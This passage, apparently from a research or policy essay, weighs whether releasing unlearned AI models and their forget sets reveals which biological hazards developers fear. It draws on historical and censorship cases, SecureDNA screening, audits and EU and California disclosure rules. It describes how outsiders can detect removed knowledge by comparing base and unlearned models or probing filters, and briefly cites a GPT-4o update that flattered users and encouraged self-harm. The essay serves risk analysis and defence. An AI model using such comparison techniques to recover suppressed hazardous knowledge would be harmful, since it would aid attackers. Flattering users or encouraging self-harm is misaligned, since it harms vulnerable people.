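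Refusals are also a noisy guide to hazards that could cause mass casualties. Companies train models to refuse many kinds of requests, including ones that are merely offensive or illegal. A forget set devoted to biological weapons would be much more selective.

### Where a forget set would reveal more

The reply that hazard lists are already public is strongest for the coarser levels of detail:

| Level of detail | Already public | What a developer's own forget set could add |
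|---|---|---|
| That something was removed | Some companies announce that they filter | Confirmation, if the developer had said nothing |
| Domain | Company policies, access schemes, WMDP | Almost nothing for biology, chemistry or cybersecurity |
| Topic | WMDP's categories and questions | Areas that WMDP's authors left out, and which topics matter most |
| Item | Organisms on control lists, proxy questions | Which facts or papers the developer's experts singled out |

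The reply that this information is already public is close to conclusive for broad domains. An adversary who discovers that a model lacks knowledge of biological weapons learns nothing they couldn't have read in the developer's safety policy. Most of what experiments on language models have so far extracted about hazardous knowledge is at this level.

How much a release reveals about which topics a developer considers hazardous depends on where the forget set came from. If the developer uses WMDP's papers, the release reveals almost nothing beyond what anyone can read in WMDP's questions. But a developer that hires its own specialists may include areas that Li and colleagues decided they couldn't list publicly, and an adversary couldn't then get the same information from any public document. The forget set might also cover only a few of WMDP's categories, which would show the developer's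 priorities among topics that the public list doesn't rank.

A topic's absence from a forget set is a less reliable sign of what a developer thinks than its inclusion, because the developer may keep a topic it considers dangerous if too many chemists, doctors or security engineers need it. Li and colleagues concentrated on knowledge useful for attacks because removing defensive knowledge would hurt people who protect the public. They also left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments, despite writing 408 questions about it.

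The reply that this information is already public is weakest for individual items. Control lists name organisms, and WMDP contains questions about particular facts, but neither identifies the most dangerous findings in the published literature. If experts compiled a forget set from dangerous papers, it would show an adversary which papers to read, even if all of them were already publicly available. But an adversary would have to reconstruct that list from the model, and nobody has shown that this is possible for hazardous knowledge.

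It is unknown how often developers' own forget sets go beyond the public lists, because the developers who have published detailed methods mostly relied on WMDP to decide what counts as hazardous. OpenAI had its own filters and experts when it prepared gpt-oss, but it named only the domain. Nobody outside the company can tell whether those filters cover the same topics as WMDP's six categories or a narrower set.

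## Historical cases and studies of suppressed information

Even a signal that goes beyond the public lists does harm only if an adversary notices it and changes plans because of it. Two stories about biological weapons are often cited as evidence that this happens, including by Lewis and colleagues. In the first, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. In the second, Japan concluded from the Geneva Protocol's ban on germ warfare that Western powers thought such weapons were useful. The evidence for the first is much better than for the second.

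### Al-Qaeda's message of April 1999

On 15 April 1999, Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote to Muhammad Atef, who ran al-Qaeda's military committee, about a book he had been reading on chemical and biological weapons. He remarked that al-Qaeda became aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to make. The message was among the files on two computers that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The seller said they had been stolen from Atef's office. Pita and Gunaratna quote the message at length in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*.

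Evidence of motive is rarely this direct. Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to credit his enemies with the idea unless he believed it. Bakerlee and Alexanian list the message first among the examples of harmful information they give biosecurity students. They write that al-Qaeda "only became aware of and began pursuing" biological weapons because of the warnings, but the passage that the Combating Terrorism Center quotes covers only how al-Qaeda became aware of them.

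Al-Qaeda had other reasons to pursue such weapons. Harmouch (2026) attributes its work on weapons of mass destruction to a longstanding ambition, which bin Laden called a religious duty in 1998, a year before the message. Al-Qaeda's formal structure, which dates from the early 1990s, included a committee for these weapons. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced the group's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway.

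These explanations are compatible, because a group that already wanted a weapon of mass destruction could still have learned from American officials' warnings that biological weapons were promising. The warnings would then be an attention hazard in the strict sense, since they would have affected only the group's choice of weapon.

It is uncertain which warnings al-Zawahiri meant. The Combating Terrorism Center article suggests a November 1997 television appearance by William Cohen, the American defense secretary. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of a biological agent, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. A photograph of Cohen with the bag was allegedly found in Afghanistan. Leitenberg (2019), in *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, blames the "severely overheated" American discussion as a whole. He thinks the government greatly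 exaggerated the threat, so he has a stake in the argument, but he relies on al-Zawahiri's own words.

The rest of the message shows that once al-Qaeda had chosen a direction, it had plenty to read but lacked people who could use it. The book had led al-Zawahiri to scientific articles and other books, and he attached a list so that Atef could find someone to obtain them. An ordinary bibliography had given him more detailed guidance than any official warning. He also thought that "looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to proceed, and a second message, in June 1999, again stressed the need for qualified people.

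Al-Qaeda's programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. A Pakistani microbiologist travelled to Europe for the group but failed to get a dangerous strain of the bacterium it wanted, and complained about money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree in science, worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion. He then tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but the scientist he approached there refused to help. Malaysian police arrested the replacement that December. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme was more advanced than intelligence agencies had first thought. Leitenberg calls the work "extremely incompetent" and finds that the group never obtained a strain capable of causing disease.

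Public alarm does not seem to reliably draw terrorists to biological weapons. In autumn 2001, someone posted anthrax to several American addresses and killed five people. American officials then warned of bioterrorism far more often than before, and the government appropriated $64 billion for defence against it. Yet Leitenberg found no public sign that any other international terrorist group had started to develop biological agents in the years that followed. Some groups did express interest. In April 2009, the Islamic State of Iraq announced that its fighters were in "great need" of chemical and biological agents. Warnings may therefore affect such groups' interest in these weapons more than their ability to make them.

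The message is good evidence that an adversary can take a hint from public concern, but this hint was extremely broad. It pointed to a whole class of weapons, which al-Qaeda's leaders may have given little thought before the late 1990s. Today, nobody needs to find a gap in a language model's knowledge to learn that people worry about those weapons.

### Japan and the Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol, signed in June 1925, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), the Japanese delegation's report on the treaty inspired Ishii Shiro, the army doctor who later founded and led Japan's biological weapons programme. He argued that biological weapons must have significant potential, since otherwise nobody would have bothered to prohibit them. An adversary who noticed a gap in a model could reason the same way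 about the missing knowledge.

Historians disagree about how firmly to state this. In *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, which draws on thirty years of research, Tsuneishi (2005) writes only that "it is said" that the signing of the Protocol first convinced Ishii. The evidence for al-Qaeda is much stronger because it comes from a leader's own private message.

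The timing is also consistent with other causes. Ishii did not get his first laboratory until 1932, seven years after the signing. By then he had spent two years visiting research facilities in America and Europe, and had concluded that Japan would fall behind without its own programme. Japan had also just occupied Manchuria, where he could experiment on prisoners out of sight. Fear of foreign rivals and an army willing to pay could have produced the programme without the treaty.

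Other governments responded to the same text in very different ways. The Soviet Union had a research programme as early as 1925. Britain set up a committee in 1936 in response to intelligence about Germany, and the United States established a formal programme only in 1943. Germany ratified the Protocol in 1929 but never made biological weapons a priority. The ban alone can't explain why Japan went so much further than the rest. It may still have mattered a great deal if it persuaded Ishii, since he persuaded the Japanese army.

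Ishii's case complicates the idea that capable adversaries gain little from a pointer to hazardous knowledge. As a microbiologist, he already knew that germs cause disease. If the story is true, he learned from the treaty that other governments took biological weapons seriously, and he used this to persuade his superiors. A skilled adversary might likewise get no new ideas from a model's gaps but use them to argue for funding one idea over another.

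Ishii's biological weapons were mostly a failure. His network had a staff of 10,045 by the end of 1939. The deadliest of its attacks on Chinese cities in 1940 and 1941 killed 106 people in Ningbo, which Tsuneishi judges a military failure given the risks the bomber crews took. Ishii admitted to a superior in 1941 that spreading disease on purpose was harder than he had thought. During a campaign in 1942, the weapons caused more than 10,000 casualties among Japan's own troops, including over 1,700 deaths, and the army's general staff lost all confidence in the weapons.

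Staff at the main Japanese site nonetheless killed an estimated 3,000 prisoners, and estimates of the dead and injured from Japanese biological warfare, mostly civilians, range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands. Carus (2017), in *A Short History of Biological Warfare*, points out that almost all the known victims of biological warfare were Chinese people killed in these operations. Al-Qaeda's failed programme harmed nobody because it barely existed. A state can fail by its own standards and still kill a great many people, so even a small chance that a signal will influence a state is serious.

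The 1925 Geneva Protocol effectively banned only the first use of chemical and biological weapons, and left countries free to develop and stockpile them. But Zanders (2025) argues in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the treaty made such warfare illegitimate and so laid the foundations for eliminating both classes of weapon decades later. The treaty could not have done this without naming the weapons it banned.

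### Two disputes over publication

The al-Qaeda and Japanese cases concern broad domains. Disputes over scientific papers come closer to the finest level of detail, because someone in authority singles out a particular finding as too dangerous to share.

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta about his experiments on H5N1, a strain of bird flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Both submitted papers to leading journals, but a US biosecurity advisory board recommended against publishing them in full. The dispute drew in the World Health Organization and several governments, and the Dutch government tried to use export controls to restrict Fouchier's work. Researchers temporarily halted such experiments. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after the scientists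 had revised the papers, and both papers appeared that year.

Lewis and colleagues say the arguments on each side remain largely unresolved. Opponents feared that publication would make it much easier for someone to create a damaging strain, while supporters thought health agencies needed the results to watch for a natural one.

The attempt at secrecy failed badly. Fouchier had already described the work in public before the board considered it, and the recommendation turned two specialist papers into international news. Anyone following the story could learn which findings most alarmed the government's advisers. By 2024 one of the papers was so familiar that Bakerlee and Alexanian listed it among subjects newcomers could safely discuss. There is no public evidence that anyone has used either paper to cause harm, although a state weapons programme would probably keep such use secret.

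The dispute also had a benefit, in that funders adopted new policies for checking proposed experiments in advance, when they can still refuse quietly. A developer who decides what to leave out before training a model is in a similar position.

The second dispute attracted much less public attention, and its main harm was that an error lasted longer than it should have. In 2013 researchers reported a new form of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. Scientists normally place genetic sequences in a public database, but the researchers asked to publish without doing so. The journal agreed, citing the lack of an antitoxin. Readers therefore learned that experts were alarmed, and why, without having access to the sequence.

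Withholding the sequence kept it from potential attackers, but also from most of the scientists who might have developed a treatment or checked the claim. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original papers on how unusual the toxin was and whether existing antitoxins worked. One commentator on the reassessment wrote that it is unethical to impede rival researchers for personal or commercial reasons. Lewis and colleagues think even the worst outcome would probably have been a new terror weapon, not a global catastrophe, so the case for at least limited disclosure was fairly strong.

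An adversary guided by the secrecy would have chosen this toxin for a property it apparently lacked. A developer's forget set could contain similar mistakes, and hiding the set would keep outside experts from correcting them.

### Measuring the effects of suppression

Single cases can't show how often suppression backfires. Political scientists and computer scientists have measured it more systematically, though they studied ordinary internet users.

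Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied a clear case of censorship backfiring. The Chinese government abruptly blocked Instagram on the mainland on 29 September 2014, during pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts compared social media users' behaviour before and after the block, using records of millions of individual actions, and found that the block prompted millions of people to acquire virtual private networks (VPNs), which route internet traffic around censorship. One VPN app rose from outside the thousand most downloaded iPhone apps in China to the top ten.

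The new VPN users had not been especially political, but once they had the software, many joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked years earlier, and began reading banned Wikipedia pages about politics. The government's attempt to hide pictures of one protest therefore led some people to gain access to almost everything else it censored.

In *Censored*, published the same year, Roberts argues that this outcome is unusual. Most Chinese censorship works by friction, making information take a little more time, money or effort to get. A determined person could get a VPN at any time, but only a small minority of the city residents Roberts surveyed used one. People seldom go to any trouble for information they aren't looking for. The Instagram block was different because it was sudden and took away something people used every day, so they noticed immediately and had a reason to find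 a way round it.

By this reasoning, most unlearning should cause no public reaction. Few people ask a chatbot about dangerous pathogens every day, so hardly anyone would miss the answers. A reaction is more likely if the removal also damages a popular ability. RMU lowered scores on general virology and computer security, and security engineers who lost this help in a new model would complain, compare it with the old one and publish the differences.

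Search engines provide a closer parallel to a missing topic. Europe's right to be forgotten lets people ask Google to drop certain links from the results for their names, but the pages stay online. In *The Right to Be Forgotten in the Media*, Xue, Magno and colleagues (2016) analysed 283 British news pages that Google was known to have delisted. The most common subjects included violent crime, road accidents, drugs and financial misconduct. They worked out who had made the request for 80 of the pages' subjects.

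Xue, Magno and colleagues then looked for delistings that nobody had reported. An outsider who knows which kinds of story people tend to want removed can collect old articles of those kinds, search for the names in them and see which articles are missing from the results. In a trial of this method, they found two previously unknown delisted pages and identified the people who had asked for the removals.

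The trial found only two cases, but it was only meant to show that the method works. Like most of the attacks on unlearned models, the method needed a list of candidates, which came from the old articles. The removals also revealed who was embarrassed by which story, which the newspaper's archive alone would not show.

### The names ChatGPT would not say

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it could not write the name "David Mayer". It would begin a reply, stop partway and show an error message. People shared the discovery online, tried other names and within days found several more that caused the same failure, as Benj Edwards reported for Ars Technica in *Certain Names Make ChatGPT Grind to a Halt, and We Know Why* (2024).

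Some of the reasons were easy to guess. One name belonged to an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal, and another to an American law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a scandal. By trying the names in both ChatGPT and OpenAI's separate interface for software developers, users in effect compared two versions of the same system. The names caused no trouble in the developer interface, which suggested that OpenAI had added a filter to ChatGPT without changing the underlying model.

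They correctly identified "David Mayer" as a blocked name, but their guesses about the reason were much less successful. Many people suspected that a member of the Rothschild banking family with that name had requested the block. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and soon unblocked it.

The David Mayer case is the closest AI example of the everyday Streisand effect, but it involved a very conspicuous filter on a company's own service. If ChatGPT had given a dull or slightly wrong answer about David Mayer, probably nobody would have noticed. An unlearned model that produces gibberish is more likely to attract such attention than one that gives a plausible wrong answer.

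The incident also shows how quickly people who mean no harm can do an adversary's work. Users, most of them amused or suspicious, tested names in large numbers and posted the results publicly.

### Why successful suppression is hard to see

These stories are a biased sample. People remember Barbra Streisand's lawsuit because it failed. When a request to remove a photograph succeeds quietly, nobody writes about it, so nobody can cite it later as a case where suppression worked.

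Reported cases can greatly exaggerate how often suppression backfires, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that people try to suppress 1,000 pieces of information and that 10 of the attempts backfire. Journalists report nine of the 10 backfires, because they make good stories, but only one in a hundred of the 990 successes, or about 10. Someone who knew only the reported cases would see nine backfires among 19 and conclude that suppression backfires almost half the time, when the true rate is 1%.

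In 2001, Australian scientists published an unexpected result with a mouse virus, and other researchers argued about whether they should have. Lewis and colleagues mention stories that circulated at the time about laboratories that had destroyed their virus stocks after a surprising and possibly dangerous result and never published it. If the stories are true, those researchers kept the information from spreading, so historians can't count these cases or say what the researchers found.

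The record is also missing cases on the other side, because a government that followed a hint and built a weapon would keep it secret. Carus notes that much about biological warfare remains unknown, in some cases because officials deliberately destroyed records and in others because the material is still classified. Al-Zawahiri's remark came to light because a reporter happened to buy a computer in Kabul. Historians therefore can't estimate how often signals of concern have influenced adversaries.

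### Curious publics and determined adversaries

The studies of censorship describe people with a mild interest in what they can't see. Most give up at a small obstacle, and some react strongly when they lose something familiar. Neither finding predicts how an adversary would behave. Al-Qaeda's leaders replaced a scientist who had failed them, and their next recruit tried to restart the work in another country after losing his laboratory. Ishii's unit kept working on new weapons after the army's leaders had stopped believing in the old ones.

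Friction can still matter to determined adversaries by adding to the difficulties they already have. Al-Qaeda's programme lacked money, skill and access to the right strain, and each further obstacle would have taken up time it turned out not to have. But comparing models takes an afternoon, which will not deter an adversary willing to spend two years on a project.

Public attention is also easier to measure than an adversary's interest. Hobbs and Roberts could count VPN users, and reporters could watch people testing names on ChatGPT. A rise in searches for a suppressed topic would show public curiosity, but almost everyone searching would be harmless, and one adversary who quietly changed plans would not show up in those figures. A developer therefore could not reliably judge from the public reaction to an unlearned model whether its release had informed someone dangerous or led to harm.

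No documented case appears to link an unlearned or filtered model to an adversary's choice of topic. That is only mildly reassuring, because such models are recent, few people use them, and an adversary who had learned something from one would have no reason to say so. The two historical cases are loose analogies. Al-Qaeda's leaders heard American officials repeat their fears in public, and Ishii had a treaty that named the weapons. By contrast, an adversary studying a model would have to detect the gap, work out what was missing, and conclude that the developer had removed it because it was dangerous.

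## Release practices that limit the signal and what they cost

A developer can make each of these steps harder for an adversary by removing a broader range of knowledge from the model, withholding other versions that would help someone interpret what is missing, and saying less about what it removed. These precautions also affect honest people, who may lose useful knowledge or the means to check the developer's work.

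### Choices about the model

If a developer removes a whole field, the removal of any one topic in it is much weaker evidence that the topic is dangerous, as the worked example showed.

Removing broad areas of knowledge may also protect better than removing narrow ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the work so far that filtering out entire scientific or engineering domains makes safeguards more durable, while filtering out niche scientific topics does not. Developers therefore have reason to filter broadly whether they want a durable safeguard or want to hide which knowledge they consider hazardous.

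Filtering out a field makes a model less useful to people who need that field for good purposes. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities closely tied to beneficial ones, as attacking computer networks is to defending them. A developer might accept this loss in a general chatbot but not in a model meant for hospital laboratories.

Experiments support the claim of durability, but the claim that filtering broadly hides a developer's priorities rests on reasoning. Nobody appears to have asked testers to find the most dangerous topic within a broadly filtered domain.

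Filtering before training avoids the side effects that made unlearned models easy to detect. It can also take little computing power. The Deep Ignorance filter used less than 1% of the amount used to train the model. But Casper and colleagues warn that poor filtering may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, and the developer may then have to train the model again. A developer who uses unlearning can adjust the forget set and repeat a much shorter procedure.

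Researchers can best measure a filter's effect by comparing the filtered model with an otherwise identical model trained without the filter. Publishing the unfiltered model lets an adversary make the same comparison, but if the developer keeps it private, outsiders have to accept the developer's account of the filter. For the largest models, an unfiltered version may not exist, because few companies would pay for a second training run just to measure a filter.

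Withholding the base model prevents the most revealing comparisons. The developer also has to withhold checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, because one from shortly before the unlearning would serve an adversary almost as well as the base model. The best evidence that this helps comes from Zhong and Raghunathan's backdoor tests, where detection became much less reliable for three of the five models when the base weights weren't available. The drawback is that researchers can't study how the model changed during training. A developer who starts from someone else's public model can't withhold the base model.

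Ideally, unlearning would leave no trace for an outsider to find. Tiwary and colleagues tried to achieve this with an addition to existing unlearning methods. The original model drafts each answer, and the system compares the probabilities that the original and unlearned models assign to that draft. If the original assigns a much higher probability, the draft probably contains unlearned content, so the system rejects it and tries again with the offending words suppressed.

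In tests on fictional authors, this reduced what an attacker could learn from the answers. The attacker's advantage against RMU fell from 0.23 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 means guesswork and 0.5 means certainty. But on news articles, where the forgotten and retained material overlapped heavily, the system also rejected correct answers to harmless questions, which lowered the average score for retained knowledge from 0.57 to 0.38. Hazardous biology overlaps with ordinary biology in much the same way.

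The method doesn't suit open weights, because anyone who downloaded both models could run the original without the check. When an unlearning method leaves too faint a trace to audit, Tiwary and colleagues first deliberately widen the difference between the two versions. They warn that someone with the weights of either version could in theory use that difference to extract the exact data the developer deleted. Nobody has shown that a hazardous domain can be unlearned without leaving a trace in the published model.

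A developer can also offer partial access to a model before publishing its weights, a step it can't reverse. Casper and colleagues recommend research on this kind of staged deployment, which lets a developer change its plans if something goes wrong. They note that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, but could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Before publishing an unlearned model, a developer could ask trusted testers to work out what knowledge it had removed. The testers would need the weights, because a chat service would show them only part of what the public could later inspect.

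### Choices about what to publish

The developer's own documents may reveal more than the model does. The simplest precaution is to name only the domain, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. This hides topics and items from people who only read the documents, but not from people who test the model.

Researchers can publish work on proxy knowledge instead of the hazards themselves, as WMDP did. Its test on withheld questions suggests that proxies work well as substitutes in experiments. But a good proxy has to resemble the real hazard, so it also gives some indication of where the hazard lies.

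A developer can also share its forget set only with vetted researchers. This keeps the exact documents from the public while letting some independent experts look for mistakes. How well this works depends on how carefully the developer vets people and how many it admits. WMDP's biology papers had several hundred downloads despite an application form.

This table compares the precautions. The last column covers only the evidence that each one hides something, since there may be good evidence for a precaution's other benefits.

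| Practice | Channel it closes | What it could hide | Main cost | Evidence that it hides anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a broad domain | The model | Topic and item | Useful knowledge of the field | Reasoned |
| Filtering before training, with no public twin | The model and comparison | Signs of editing, topic and item | Mistakes may require retraining, and outsiders can't measure the filter | Reasoned |
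| Withholding the base model and checkpoints | Comparison | Topic and item | Less research on the model | Tested on backdoors, not on hazards |
| Unlearning without traces | The model | That something was removed | Needs private weights so far | Tested on fictional authors, news and books |
| Naming only the domain | Documents | Topic and item | Results are hard to compare | Reasoned |
| Using proxies in public research | Documents | The most dangerous items | Proxies lie close to real hazards | Tested as substitutes, not as concealment |
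| Giving the forget set to vetted researchers | Documents | Item, and sometimes topic | Fewer people can find mistakes | Reasoned |

The precautions depend on one another. Withholding the forget set does little to conceal the removed topics if the base model is public and comparing it with the unlearned model can reveal them. Hiding the base model doesn't conceal the topics if the accompanying paper lists them.

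### How DNA screening hides its hazard list

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem. They need to refuse orders for dangerous sequences, but a public list of what to refuse would show an adversary which sequences experts fear. SecureDNA, a foundation that runs a free screening service, says a public list can't be used to block newly emerging threats without giving potential adversaries blueprints. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) adds that naming an emerging threat on a public list would make it credible, which is close to Bostrom's attention hazard.

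The service checks orders against a hidden list as follows:

1. The company's computer cuts an order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 letters long.
2. It masks each piece with a random number and sends it to a group of key servers.
3. The key servers scramble the masked piece with a secret key, without learning what the piece is.
4. The company's computer removes the mask, leaving a code that nobody can easily turn back into DNA.
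5. It sends the codes to a database, which holds the hazard list only in the same scrambled form and reports any matches.

DNA has four letters, so there are 4³⁰ possible 30-letter pieces, or about a billion billion. If the scrambling method didn't use a secret key, someone with enough computing power could scramble them all and compare the results with the database. Under SecureDNA's design, they would need the key servers' help for each piece, and the servers limit how many they will process.

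No single server holds the key. Baum and colleagues describe one arrangement in which five servers each hold a share of it, and any three can do the scrambling together. The servers replace their shares regularly, for example every two weeks, so an intruder would have to break into several servers within the same period.

Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA made by providers in the United States, Europe and China. Over 99% of the sequences passed. Every gene the system would have refused was closely related to a listed hazard, so hiding the list did not lead to random refusals.

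At least one person still has to know the list. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2026) describes a curator who fills the database and can see its contents, although Baum and colleagues say that by design nobody holds the whole list in readable form. Someone would likewise have to compile a developer's forget set and would know what is in it.

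SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that keeping its hazard list secret was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. The team thought secrecy mattered for the relatively few new hazards that are not yet widely known. Sherman and colleagues consider secrecy an important goal, and point out that a much simpler system would be enough if the list didn't have to be secret.

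### Why open weights can't copy it

SecureDNA keeps its list of hazardous DNA sequences on computers that it controls, but an unlearned model carries the effects of its developer's list in the file that everyone downloads. Baum and colleagues make a similar distinction between DNA synthesizers and office printers that refuse to copy banknotes. A printer can safely store its rules for recognising money because criminals couldn't do much with them, whereas information about biological threats stored in a DNA synthesizer could help someone who extracted it.

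A developer that releases open weights also can't limit how many questions people ask, because they can run the model on their own computers. Nor can it change a key every two weeks in a file that people have already copied.

Query limits would do less to hide which topics a developer considers hazardous. They protect SecureDNA because there are so many possible sequences. A biology textbook covers thousands of topics at most, and a patient user could ask even a hosted chatbot about all of them. The number of possibilities would begin to offer similar protection only at the level of individual findings.

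Developers might use the method earlier, when they check their training data. A trusted organisation could keep a hidden list of hazardous documents, and developers could check their data against it without receiving the list. Nobody appears to have built this for language models. Each developer would still see which of its own documents matched, and after checking hundreds of millions of them, it would have reconstructed much of the list. The method would reduce the number of people who handle the full list, but the finished model would have the same gap in its knowledge, and outsiders could still study it.

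### The case for disclosure

Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether these safeguards work. Casper and colleagues report that filtering greatly reduced knowledge of biological risks in some models but seemed ineffective in gpt-oss. They can't compare the models precisely because model documentation often omits how much data the developer filtered and how much computing power it used to do so. They argue that a rigorous science of managing these risks requires openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

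Much of this openness would give an adversary very little information. A developer could publish the share of documents it removed, the computing power it used and its filter's error rate without naming a topic. A very small share might suggest a narrow and therefore informative forget set, but an adversary couldn't tell from the number alone what was in it.

It is harder to prove that a developer removed what it claims. Lin, Ding and colleagues point out in *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) that users without privileged access can't tell whether a company has unlearned their data, and that companies have little incentive to do it properly because it makes their models worse. They mention Everalbum and Clearview AI, which kept people's data after explicit requests to delete it. A company that announces the removal of hazardous knowledge could similarly overstate how much it removed.

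Inspecting a model's weights may not establish whether it has undergone unlearning. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show that training on different datasets can produce the same model, so a finished model doesn't prove which data went into it. They conclude that a company can demonstrate unlearning only by showing that it followed a particular procedure.

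This strict standard makes most sense for personal data, where the question is whether a record still influences the model at all. With hazardous knowledge, people mainly want to know what the model can help someone do, which they can test directly if they know what to ask. Anyone can check a claim about "biology" against WMDP, but only someone who knows that a developer also removed an unlisted topic would think to test for it.

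### Auditing a hidden removal

One way to keep the forget set secret is to audit the unlearning method on harmless data. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) proposes an audit in which the auditor divides some data into batches. A random half of the batches go into training, and the developer's method then unlearns them. The other half are left out. The auditor then tries to tell from the unlearned model which batches were used in training. If the unlearning worked perfectly, the auditor could only guess.

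The audit measures failure with ε (epsilon). A method satisfies a given ε if no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely with the unlearned model as with one that never saw the data, or vice versa. At ε = 0 the two models are indistinguishable. Sarmasarkar and colleagues calculate a lower bound on ε from the auditor's success. The bounds were very small for methods with a mathematical guarantee, but often exceeded 50 or 60 for common methods without one. At ε = 50, an outcome could be more than 10²¹ times as likely with one model as with the other.

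The tests used photographs of everyday objects and the text of Shakespeare. An auditor could check a developer's method on similarly harmless material, so the developer wouldn't have to reveal any hazardous topic. But the auditor would have to train and unlearn many times, which is impractical for a large language model. A good result would also show only that the method can work, not that the developer applied it to the right documents.

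Some other audits need access that a cautious developer would refuse to give the public. *TAPE* (2025) judges unlearning from the differences between the model before and after, so the auditor needs both versions. An outsider can use the same pair to look for removed topics, and Xue and colleagues found that it also exposes records the developer kept.

A mathematical result about audits that only put questions to a model may appear to rule out private auditing altogether. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, imagine a model owner who may secretly carry out only part of the promised unlearning. The auditor follows the rules but is curious about the rest of the training data. Tang and colleagues prove that an audit that reliably catches the owner must also help the auditor work out whether particular records are still in that data. For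 a large training set and a fixed number of questions, their result is approximately

β ≥ min(κ, 1) × (1 − α − α′)

Here α is the chance that the audit passes incomplete unlearning, α′ is the chance that it fails honest unlearning, and β is the auditor's advantage over guessing whether a particular record remains. κ (kappa) is larger when that record and the forget set affect the model similarly. When the forget set is at most a tenth of the data, Tang and colleagues give a κ of at least about 0.2 for the most exposed records. If both error rates are 5%, the auditor's advantage for those records is at least about 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

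The proof rests on strong assumptions. It covers convex models, which, unlike language models, have a single best setting of the weights. It also assumes that the auditor can't tailor questions to the record being checked, that random noise blurs the answers, and that the auditor can train comparison models on similar data. Tang and colleagues found the same trend in small neural networks that classified shopping records and images, but their proof doesn't extend to these networks, and they did not test a language model.

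The result concerns leaks about which examples are in the retained data, not leaks of the forget set, which the auditor knows from the start. Such leaks matter if the retained data include medical records, but much less if they are ordinary scientific papers. The leak shrinks as the forget set grows, and a forget set a hundred times larger reduces κ to about a tenth. For open weights, the leak adds little to the existing risk, since anyone can already query the model without limit.

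The bigger obstacle for hazardous knowledge is the assumption that the auditor has the forget set. A developer can't have its removals checked topic by topic unless someone else knows the topics. It can disclose them only to a government institute or a few vetted specialists, but then the public has to trust their word.

An auditor could publish its inspection plans and its verdict without publishing the forget set. Lin and colleagues prove in a game-theoretic model that announcing how intensively an auditor will inspect is more cost-effective than keeping it secret, because companies respond to the commitment.

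### What the law makes developers disclose

The European Union requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including open-source models, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to name the main datasets and describe their other sources, including the most important websites they copied. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

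The notice covers the removal of illegal content but not specifically the removal of hazardous knowledge. A published paper on a dangerous pathogen is normally legal. The Commission also says it designed the template to protect confidential details, including exactly how providers curate their data. A developer can therefore probably comply without describing its hazard filter.

Unlearning may create a greater duty to disclose than filtering. A summary of training content would leave out filtered documents because the model never trains on them. But methods such as RMU fine-tune the model on the forget set, and the summary has to cover data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning. If regulators read the rule this way, a developer would have to disclose something about its forget set, although a general description would probably be enough for a private collection.

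European rules also limit one of the precautions. If a company modifies an existing model so much that it legally becomes the provider of a new one, the notice requires it to name the original model in its summary. Outsiders then know which base model to use for a comparison.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety documents. Developers may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they redacted and justify the redaction, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A developer could therefore name a domain and redact the topics, but it would have to acknowledge the redaction.

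### One release under two policies

Suppose a developer removes knowledge of 12 biology topics from its model before publishing the weights. Public benchmarks already cover eight of them, and the developer's own specialists added the other four. The numbers are invented, as in the earlier example.

Under the first policy, the developer publishes everything, including the forget set, the unlearning code and the base model. Under the second, it publishes only the unlearned model, a statement that it removed hazardous biology and the model's scores on public tests. A government institute and 50 vetted researchers receive the rest in confidence. This is what different people would learn:

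| Who | Full publication | Domain description with vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| A casual reader | All 12 topics | That the domain is biology |
| An amateur who wants to cause harm | All 12 topics, including four that no public list contains | The domain, and perhaps gaps in topics they think to test |
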